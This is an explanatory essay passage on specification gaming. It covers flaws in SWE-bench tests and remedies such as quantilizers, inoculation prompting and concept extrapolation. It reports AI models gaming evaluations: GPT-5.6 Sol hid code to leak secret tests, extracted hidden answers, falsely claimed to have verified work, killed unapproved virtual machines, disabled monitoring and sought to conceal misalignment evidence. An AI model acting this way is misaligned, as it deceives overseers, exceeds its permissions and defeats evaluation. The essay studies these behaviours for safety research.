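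Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that broad misalignment after narrow training is also uneven, with some questions bringing it out much more than others. They could partly predict which questions would do so from a model's internal activity on them before the narrow training. They also varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the training examples equally well and stay better behaved elsewhere, but they found no strong case of this. Broad misalignment may therefore be something these models readily learn from such examples, rather than an accident of a particular training run.

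## What deployed systems do with tests that stand in for a goal

AI companies train and compare coding agents (language models that can edit files and run programs) partly by checking whether the agents' code passes a set of tests. The test suite works as a value specification, like the fifty jumbled lists for the sorting program. The definition $D$ is "the tests pass", and the intended concept $C$ is that the agent has done the job.

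SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of this kind, came out in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task comes from a problem that was reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and later fixed. The agent gets the report and the old code, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent never sees the tests, and its patch counts as a solution only if all of them pass.

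The projects' programmers wrote the tests to check one existing fix, but the benchmark applies them to thousands of patches written later.

### Correct patches that fail

In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of those 500. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 tasks (59.4 per cent).

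In 49 of these tasks, the tests require details that a correct patch doesn't need. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for things that the description leaves out. For example, one programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. Those tests may match what the original programmer wanted quite well, but the description doesn't convey it. The other seven tasks have various other problems.

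OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct patches can cause such failures, so the 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks had no such flaws, the figure for all 500 would be 16.4 per cent. OpenAI also had some interest in the result because it was reviewing its own models' failures, but anyone can check the examples it published.

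A smaller study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), found this problem less often. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes.) METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review patches that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch among the failures in only one of 27 tasks, but the sample is too small to rule out a true share of 16 per cent. The maintainers were also judging particular patches, whereas OpenAI's reviewers could consider whether the tests would reject any correct patch someone might write.

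A model can also pass an unfair test because it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, so its pass on that task is poor evidence of programming skill.

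### Wrong patches that pass

In one SWE-bench task, Django, software for building websites, had to give a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only passwords that were already text. Correct and incorrect patches behaved identically on those, so the test accepted 25 patches that didn't convert other passwords to text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) exposed the fault by adding a test with a password that wasn't text.

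To find such gaps throughout the benchmark, the researchers had a language model write wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. They applied the stronger tests to 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests, and rejected 2,184, or 19.78 per cent. A manual check of 100 rejected patches found mostly faulty logic and incomplete fixes. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests were initially too strict because they required details specific to the original fix, and the researchers had to correct them.

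These agents couldn't see the tests, so most of the wrong patches were probably ordinary mistakes. But picking the top-ranked agent still selects for a high test score. Under the stronger tests, the top agent fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent and dropped to fifth, while the new leader scored 65.4 per cent. If the stronger tests are right, picking the original leader has a regret of 3.2 percentage points.

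Tests can also miss damage that a patch does elsewhere in the program. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark inflated scores by ignoring test files that the original fix hadn't changed. Among the patches that were certainly incorrect, 36.4 per cent were wrong because they made extra changes to the program's behaviour.

METR compared the tests with a more demanding standard, review by project maintainers. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also rejected about a third of the human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before. Some of the AI patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others were only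 badly written, so the result doesn't show that half of them didn't work. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human programmers.

OpenAI's audit recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. It estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests reject correct work and others because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers judged that letting incomplete fixes pass was the main fault in 9.4 per cent of tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1 per cent. Even experienced engineers looking for gaps in a test suite can therefore disagree about how many there are.

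### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

Some evaluations give an agent enough access to find the tests or interfere with the program that scores it. In June 2025, METR reported that some models, especially o3, often got high scores on its research engineering tasks by exploiting the evaluation software. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an attempt to repeat this finding on the task easiest to exploit, making a training script run faster.

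*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapted METR's setting and several others to test five models. Here too, o3 exploited the settings by far the most, often after being told not to. The rates varied with the wording of the prompt, and the judge was a language model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings, some unrelated to code, and every model exploited its instructions or scoring at least some of the time. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest rates.

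By June 2026, cheating was common enough to spoil METR's (2026) attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. This horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

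METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation, or using strategies the task disallows, to get a better result. In one task, the model Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

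To see why this matters so much for a time horizon, suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths (the numbers here are invented).

| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Cheating | Failures | Success rate if cheating is failure | Success rate without cheating attempts | Success rate if cheating is success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
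| 8 hours | 6 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 86% | 90% |
| 32 hours | 2 | 6 | 2 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the horizon is between 8 and 32 hours. If METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the horizon would be 32 hours, but that figure would depend on only four attempts at the longest tasks. If cheating counts as success, the model succeeds more than half the time at every task length, so the horizon is longer than the longest task.

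METR's actual estimates for Sol follow the same pattern. When cheating attempts counted as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When they were excluded, it was 71 hours, and the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. When they counted as successes, it was over 270 hours, far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is close to that for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and that the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

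METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. That could be too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, or too high, if METR missed some of the cheating. Based on other benchmark scores and the general trend, METR judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

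### Whether the models knew what people wanted

An agent that forgets to convert a password may not have fully understood the task, but one that extracts the hidden answer could have understood it fully, since an agent can know what people want without pursuing it.

Some of the evidence clearly suggests that the system understood what was wanted. MIRI's survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) reports that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to them in their written reasoning, so they haven't overlooked the rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes an internal case in which Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although, according to OpenAI's monitoring, it knew that it hadn't. The script had inserted the known answer, like a sorting program that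 stores its fifty test results.

OpenAI attributes most such behaviour in coding to eagerness to finish and an overly permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumes it may do anything not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. In one case, a user allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking and killed the processes running on them. It may have misjudged what the user would accept. MIRI also quotes a finding by the researcher Thaman that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. Thaman thinks this suggests that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A rationale could also be an excuse for something the model recognises as cheating, and the text alone may not show which it is.

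METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning and found a good deal of thinking about the evaluation environment. It also reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed to focus mainly on how their evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Across a set of evaluations, its monitor detected more metagaming in Sol than in the previous model, GPT-5.5, and the behavior was notably common when the coding task was impossible.

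Written reasoning can still mislead readers about what a model will do. OpenAI found cases in which Sol recognised that its tools weren't working and sometimes planned to say so, but then presented unverified work as complete in its final answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases.

### How often this happens in ordinary use

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often models cheat in ordinary use. Researchers often design tests to give models opportunities to cheat, and companies report incidents that are striking. Benchmarks and models also keep changing, and METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how much a model cheats.

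To estimate how its models behave in real conversations, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow such use of their data. It had Sol write a new final answer to each and used an automatic judge to label the results. Sol misrepresented what work it had completed about 30 per cent less often than GPT-5.5. These conversations also contained hardly any metagaming, unlike the evaluations.

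A similar simulation of coding work inside OpenAI had a worse result. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring systems, though OpenAI says the absolute rates were low. The simulation was fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the genuine record from a pair chose the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. OpenAI's own models did the labelling, and OpenAI warns that results from its staff's work don't directly measure safety among customers.

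METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had detected the problems and shared them. METR might worry more about a future model that showed much less of this behaviour, because training could have taught it to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported Sol's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A low count of detected cheating is equally consistent with an honest model and one that hides its cheating well, and METR says that telling them apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

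## Ways to specify the concept or limit the search

Most remedies for a faulty definition either bring it closer to what people mean or make the optimiser's search less thorough.

### Pointing past the examples

Hibbard's 2001 plan was to hard-wire what a simple machine had learned about happiness. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, proposed that an AI system should instead treat whatever its programmers tell it about its goal as evidence about something outside the system. He called this external reference semantics, and used "Friendliness" for the benevolent behaviour that the programmers want. A system could represent that goal in several ways:

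- It could aim at whatever it has stored under the label "Friendliness". It can then succeed by storing something easier there.
- It could aim at a fixed description, such as fulfilling requests and respecting people's wishes. Changing the description no longer helps, but the system now has a reason to stop its programmers from correcting it. If the description lists three goals and the programmers want to delete one, the system can predict that its future self will pursue only two of its three present goals.
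- It could aim at the thing that the description approximates. A correction is then useful information about what the system is after.

Yudkowsky worked through an example in which a system is 90 per cent confident that some action is Friendly. The system models 100,000 possible worlds and what the programmer would say in each.

| What the programmer does | Worlds where the action is Friendly | Worlds where it isn't | Confidence afterwards that it is Friendly |
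| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| Objects | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Says nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One word from the programmer makes the system almost certain whether an action is good or bad. Silence slightly raises its confidence that the action is good, because programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions than on good ones. That inference is risky for unfamiliar kinds of action. If the programmer failed to notice 9,000 of 10,000 bad actions, the system's confidence after silence should fall to about 67 per cent.

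Treating the goal as something external also helps a system generalise. Yudkowsky imagined programmers telling a traffic system, one vehicle at a time, that thousands of vehicles should travel at 40 miles per hour. If the system assumes these statements have a common cause, it will expect the next vehicle to travel at 40 too, whereas if its goal is whatever the programmers say, it may have no expectation until they speak.

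The pointer also needs a definition. The system has to identify the programmers and distinguish their real opinions from words that someone, perhaps the system itself, caused them to type. Yudkowsky warned that a careless design would pursue the signals that adjust its goals, and that calling a number a "probability" doesn't make it one. He also acknowledged a circularity, since a young system believes its programmers are reliable because they told it so.

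He thought the circularity was real but not fatal. If programmers make 100 statements with 95 per cent confidence and 95 turn out to be true, the system has grounds to trust them. This works for statements the system can test, such as predictions about traffic, but less well for statements about what is good, which the system may have no independent way to check.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) discusses how a machine might learn a goal about the world rather than its own sensors. Its example is a system that should put a sandwich in a room. A printed photograph of a sandwich can fool a camera, but moving the camera would reveal the fake. A system that describes the room by what it would observe after various actions could therefore tell the photograph from a real sandwich.

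That description still fails if the system connects its sensors to a simulated room where every future observation looks right. Taylor and colleagues suggested requiring the description to change slowly. Just before the system enters the simulation, it can still look round and find no sandwich, so its description at that moment shouldn't resemble that of a room with a sandwich. The requirement would then prevent the description from changing quickly to "sandwich" once the simulation starts. They presented this as an idea to explore and hadn't formalised or tested it.

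### What people would want if they knew more

Even a system that identifies its programmers perfectly will inherit their mistakes. Yudkowsky (2004) tried to deal with this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* by aiming at what people would want under better conditions. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so following his request would not give him what he wanted.

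Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should start by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The system would act where those wishes agreed. It would also estimate how unpredictable each person's extrapolated wishes were, how far they contradicted one another, and how hard they would be to explain to the person's present self.

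He wanted to require more agreement for bringing something about than for preventing it. For example, if our distant descendants would probably place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that may be a reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes, but it isn't a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the young system would call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

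This gives a new answer to what fixes $C(x)$ on a case nobody has met. The ancient Athenians could have been wrong about slavery if they would have rejected it after learning and thinking more. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* compares judging what is right with counting apples. People can miscount, and a pill that changes how many apples they think they see doesn't change how many there are. Likewise, a pill that made someone want to kill wouldn't make killing right, because the extrapolation starts from the person's undrugged mind. A machine therefore can't change the right answer by drugging people, although it could still misread their minds.

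But someone has to define the extrapolation. Yudkowsky admitted that calling a process "volition-extrapolating" doesn't make it one, and gave the joking example of a process that replaces a person with a potted plant and interprets the movement of its leaves. Arbital makes the same point about the word "right", which a programmer has to replace with a question that a computer can work on. The process must also distinguish good arguments from other things that change a mind, such as Arbital's example of a rotating pattern that hacks the viewer's brain.

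Yudkowsky's answer was to let the process revise itself if Fred would reject the way it extrapolates him. This could correct modest errors, much as people use some of their opinions to improve the others. It offers little protection against a bad starting procedure, because that procedure also determines what Fred would reject. Armstrong's point about the order of cases applies here too, since people may end up with different values if they consider the same arguments in a different order. Nobody has run such an extrapolation, so there is no experimental evidence on how far people's wishes would converge.

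### Asking where definitions disagree

A less ambitious system could keep several definitions that fit its examples and ask a person whenever the definitions classify a case differently. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) calls finding such cases "ambiguity identification". In the story about tanks and clouds, a system that did this well would detect that its examples included no tanks on sunny days and ask how to label one.

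Taylor and colleagues describe one method, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the learner gives a verdict only when all its remaining definitions agree, and otherwise asks for the answer. If it starts with $K$ definitions that each give a definite yes or no, every question eliminates at least one, because the answer can't match definitions that disagree. The learner therefore asks at most $K - 1$ questions. If the right definition is among the $K$, it never gives a wrong verdict. Unlike the usual guarantees about average error, this one doesn't require new cases to resemble the old ones, so it still holds when an optimiser chooses them.

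However, the learner can fail without asking anything if the right definition isn't on its list. In the tennis example, none of the simple rules could express "sunny or warm". Suppose someone who wants that rule labels a sunny, cold, dry, calm day "good" and an otherwise identical rainy day "bad". Eight simple rules fit both labels, and all eight require sunshine. They would all label a warm, rainy day "bad", so the learner would confidently give the wrong answer.

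In 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple sets of definitions. One variant allows for a set that lacks the right definition, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features. Neural networks can represent far more definitions than these algorithms were built to handle.

Soares raised the more practical difficulty that a system trained on labelled examples of happy and suffering people might ask about irrelevant features first. It might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and its programmers may have lost interest by the time it asks whether happy people need brains. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but the labelled examples may not contain that information.

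Soares suggested that a system could use a good model of people to predict which questions they would care about. Language models have made this much more practical than it was in 2015, since they can usually explain why a brain matters to happiness. But people then see only the ambiguities the model selects, and they may never see an important one if the model classifies it as trivial.

The system also needs a reason to ask. Soares describes a system that gives a high rating to a future full of machines that imitate happy people. It may foresee that more training data would lower this rating and lead it to build fewer of these machines. If it chooses actions by its current ratings, it could remove the part of itself that learns from people. Yudkowsky intended his external reference semantics to prevent this by making the answer valuable to the system.

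### Finding rival definitions in unlabelled data

Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation also produces several candidates for what people meant. In episode 18 of the AXRP podcast, he described a test in which every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". The system then receives new pictures in which some smiling faces have "sad" written on them. It has to detect that expression and text no longer match, and produce one definition based on each.

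The number of possible candidates depends on how finely the digits are divided. In a simpler task, each training picture shows two zeros, one above the other, labelled "zero", or two ones labelled "one". A person would probably say that either the top digit or the bottom digit could determine the label, but any part of either digit could too, such as the upper left curve of a zero. Armstrong proposes using the new, unlabelled pictures to choose candidates. If they often pair a zero with a one, the top and bottom digits are useful candidates. If they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the system should consider those halves.

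*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) turns a similar idea into a training method. One network has several outputs, called heads, and each head learns to classify the labelled examples correctly. The heads also receive unlabelled examples from the new setting, where training pushes them towards different rules. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\sum_i E_i + \lambda \sum_{i<j} I(\hat{y}_i;\hat{y}_j),$$

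where $E_i$ is head $i$'s error on the labelled examples, $\hat{y}_i$ is its answer on the unlabelled ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's.

Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because one head could learn to give the opposite of another's answer on every new picture. Their mutual information would then be high, since each answer could be predicted from the other. A head that always answered "yes" would have no mutual information with any other head, so the full method includes another term to discourage that solution.

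A few labels then identify the head people want. Suppose there are 400 new face pictures, 100 for each combination of expression and text, and that one head has learned the expression while the other has learned the text. The two heads classify 200 of the pictures differently, and a single correct label on any of those shows which head to use. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports substantially higher performance on data with several possible interpretations. The method requires unlabelled examples and a few extra labels.

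This is good evidence that a learner can discover useful alternatives without a person naming them. But the unlabelled data must include cases that separate the alternatives. Photographs of ordinary people, for example, wouldn't lead the learner to ask about molecular smiley-faces. Designers could instead use the optimiser's own plans as unlabelled data and have the learner ask about any plan on which the heads disagree. This would still work only if at least one head had learned a rule that rejects the bad plan.

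Armstrong is hopeful about this, though the evidence so far doesn't establish that he is right. He imagined training a system on videos of happy people. The definition that fits the videos best may be "produce videos like these", but he strongly believes that a system with a good model of the world would find "make actual people happy" among the next candidates, because it fits far better than definitions involving stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. People could then reject the first definition and choose the second. He told AXRP that he hadn't proved this, and that no theory establishes that concept extrapolation must succeed or fail. He was working at Aligned AI, the company behind the CoinRun result, so he was partly assessing his own company's approach.

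Armstrong also gave a moral example. The American Declaration of Independence held that all men are created equal, and later generations extended the idea to votes for women, which the Declaration's authors hadn't intended. He counts this as a successful extrapolation. Most people would agree, though they are judging the result by the extended concept.

### Changing what the examples teach

The examples used to train models to write insecure code fitted several rules, including "harm the people you are helping". Developers can change the training so that the unwanted rule explains the examples less well, instead of asking which rule people meant.

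*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then removes the instruction when people use the model. In one small experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included an instruction to always speak Spanish, the trained model used capitals but answered in English. This is probably because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to speak it in general.

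The researchers applied the same method to insecure code, telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, the model showed almost none of the broad emergent misalignment when it had no special instructions or was told to be helpful, honest and harmless. It had instead learned to be harmful when someone asks for it.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a much larger test, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid and colleagues let models learn to cheat on coding tasks and measured how badly they behaved in other situations. By the company's own measurements, adding a single line that made cheating acceptable during training reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the models still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time.

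The method doesn't stop a model from learning the trait. *Inoculation Prompting* found that telling the insecure-code model "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also brought it back to some degree. A developer may be able to keep users from calling a model evil, but it is hard to use a coding model without mentioning code.

Results also depend on how developers apply the method. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) picked one of three inoculating prompts at random for each training example and trained the model on the whole conversation, including the prompt. This choice made the method more strongly suppress other traits that occurred alongside the unwanted one. That helps if those traits are harmful too, but it could remove traits the developers wanted.

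Concept ablation fine-tuning changes the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. Casademunt and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). They looked for directions in that activity that corresponded to unwanted concepts. If $h$ is the activity and $v$ is such a direction with length 1, they replaced $h$ during training with

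$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

For example, $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$ give $(0, 4)$. The model then has to learn the task without using the direction $v$. In the insecure-code experiment, the method reduced harmful answers about tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the training task.

Unlike adding better examples, this method doesn't require cases where the wanted and unwanted rules differ, but someone has to recognise the unwanted concept among the model's internal directions. Researchers could do this when they already knew that training on insecure code could make a model malicious. The effect of training on old bird names would have been much harder to guess in advance.

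Developers can also explain the purpose of a rule. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, does this at length and generally favours judgement over fixed rules. It gives the example of training a model to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this isn't in the person's interest. The model might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping the person. That rule and the intended one would both fit the training answers, so the constitution tries to explain why the advice is usually worth giving.

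The constitution also states that words such as "good" have their ordinary meaning. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of pointing past a description to the thing it describes. Anthropic still absolutely prohibits a few dangerous actions, such as helping someone make biological weapons, because predictable behaviour matters more for these than case-by-case judgement.

The constitution describes what Anthropic hopes its models will learn, but it doesn't show that they learn it. The control experiment with insecure code provides some evidence that reasons affect what a model learns, since giving an innocent reason for the same code prevented the broad misalignment. But that reason explained why a user wanted something, whereas the constitution explains why a model should value something. A more direct test would train two models on the same answers, include the reasons for only one of them,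 and compare the models on cases where the intended rule gives a different answer from other rules that fit the training data.

A model could also learn the reasons as facts about Anthropic without acting on them. Some coding agents have mentioned an instruction not to cheat and then cheated. Reasons still provide information about new cases that a list of approved answers leaves out, so they should help a model that is trying to do what its developers meant.

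### Accepting only clear cases

A system can also avoid the cases on which its definitions disagree. Taylor and colleagues imagined showing a machine 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make more screwdrivers. They wanted it to learn a conservative concept, so that it would make fairly ordinary ones. The simplest concept that fits the examples might allow extremely tiny screwdrivers, which would be cheaper to produce. The narrowest would allow only exact copies of the original 10,000, so the machine might be unable to make anything.

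One approach is to train a second network to distinguish new objects from the original screwdrivers, and reward the machine for fooling it. But this network may detect differences that the machine can't avoid. For instance, the machine might not have exactly the right shade of paint.

Taylor and colleagues also suggested accepting only objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers. With several candidate definitions $D_1, \dots, D_k$ that give scores, this idea becomes

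$$S(x) = \min_i D_i(x).$$

If the intended concept $C$ is one of the candidates, $S(x)$ is never higher than $C(x)$. The system may miss good options, but the option it chooses is worth at least its score, however hard it searches.

This guarantee becomes useless if the list of candidates is too long. If the list contained every definition that fitted the examples, at least one candidate would reject any new screwdriver, and the machine would again only make copies. So the list has to be short but still include the right definition. Taylor and colleagues didn't claim to know how to achieve this, or even whether "conservative concept" was a natural category.

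The cautious choice also depends on the task. A machine that makes screwdrivers can safely reject unusual ones, but a machine that protects people could harm unusual people by excluding them. Barney Clark's artificial heart put him outside several reasonable definitions of a creature with a heart. A cautious system should have protected him if *any* plausible definition included him, so it should use the highest score instead of the lowest when deciding who might be harmed.

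### Choosing at random from the best options

The remaining technical approach leaves the definition unchanged and limits the search. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a system could stop searching once it had a good enough plan, but he recognised a flaw, which Taylor and colleagues illustrate with a machine that has to be 99.9 per cent sure of making at least 1,234,567 paper clips. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which could easily meet the target.

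Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an alternative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a machine that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would choose at random from the better strategies instead of always taking the best. *When to use quantilization* defines a $q$-quantilizer as one that picks a random action from the top proportion $q$ of some base distribution, sorted by score.

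The base distribution might describe how people usually do the task. Let $B(x)$ be the probability that it gives to option $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring options until their total probability is $q$, then chooses among them in proportion to $B(x)$. So $Q(x)$ is $B(x)/q$ for the options it keeps and zero for the rest. If $c(x)$ is the harm an option does, and harm is never negative, then

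$$\sum_x Q(x)c(x) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_x B(x)c(x).$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. This bound doesn't depend on the score, so it holds however badly the score overrates an option. By contrast, the $2\varepsilon$ bound requires the score to be nearly accurate for every available option.

In the example with a million options, 1 in 10,000 was overrated. If those options are harmful and the base distribution gives every option the same probability, a quantilizer does better than a system that always takes the highest score:

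| Share of options kept | Greatest chance of a harmful choice | Greatest chance of at least one in 100 independent choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 99.997% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

When all the harmful options have the highest scores, these are the actual probabilities. Keeping the top 1 per cent is then about as risky as taking the best of 100 random options. The quantilizer limits how much more often it can choose bad options than the base distribution would, but it isn't especially good at avoiding them.

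Taylor showed that no method does better than a quantilizer against a certain worst case, in which an opponent may make any options harmful as long as the average harm under the base distribution stays small. The opponent would choose the options whose probability the system raises most relative to the base distribution. A quantilizer never multiplies any option's probability by more than $1/q$, and it raises the probability of the highest-scoring options by that full factor. No other method with the same guarantee has a higher average score.

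Choosing the base distribution is difficult, and Taylor and colleagues thought it was the main problem, because the top 1 per cent needs to include a good chance of success. Human behaviour is a fairly safe choice for a task people can already do, but it may not contain much that is better than people. Suppose only one in a billion of the molecules a chemist might propose would cure a disease, and 1 in 10,000 would be dangerous. A quantilizer that kept only the top billionth would then have no useful guarantee.

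*When to use quantilization* gives a reason to prefer human behaviour where it is good enough. Teachers may forget to mention some failures when they write a reward function, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. The failures they leave out should therefore be rare in their own behaviour, as the bound requires.

Long tasks create a further problem because increases in probability multiply across steps. A system that keeps the top 10 per cent of its options at each of three steps can make a particular sequence 1,000 times more likely than before. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions in a simplified world and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. A designer still has to decide how much extra risk to allow across the whole sequence.

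### Agents that don't search for loopholes

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that much of this work starts from the wrong kind of agent. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, he compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about finding plans that his model of his mother would rate highly. The second child has a reason to look for mistakes in that model because he benefits from them. If the first child thought of a way to fool himself about what counts as hard work, he would reject it because he would expect it to stop him working hard.

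On this view, an agent with good values doesn't need an evaluator that can withstand every possible input. This helps explain Hibbard's remark about his wife's voice. He wasn't searching for whatever would sound happiest, so he wasn't tempted by the tape recording.

An agent can still choose an overrated plan without looking for one. If it compares 100,000 plans from the million and takes the one it rates highest, it will almost certainly pick one of the overrated 100, even if it sincerely wants to do good. Turner argues that a sensible agent wouldn't choose this way. It could think of plans that serve the things it values, consider fewer of them, and be suspicious of any that seemed strangely good, as people often are when an investment promises too much. The agent's judgement wouldn't have to be right about everything, but the agent would need to know roughly when it was unreliable.

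Developers also have to produce such an agent, and training is itself a search for networks that score well. Whenever the mother's judgement is wrong, a child who cares about her ratings can do better in training than one who cares about work. Turner doesn't think training on a reward necessarily makes an agent want the reward, and the CoinRun results give his view some support. The agents showed no sign of wanting to fool anyone about the coin, though they still ignored it.

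Some current models look more like the second child, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to get round METR's tests. Turner could reply that its developers had trained it on too many tests instead of giving it better values. But its developers would still need a way to tell, before the model became powerful, which child it resembled.
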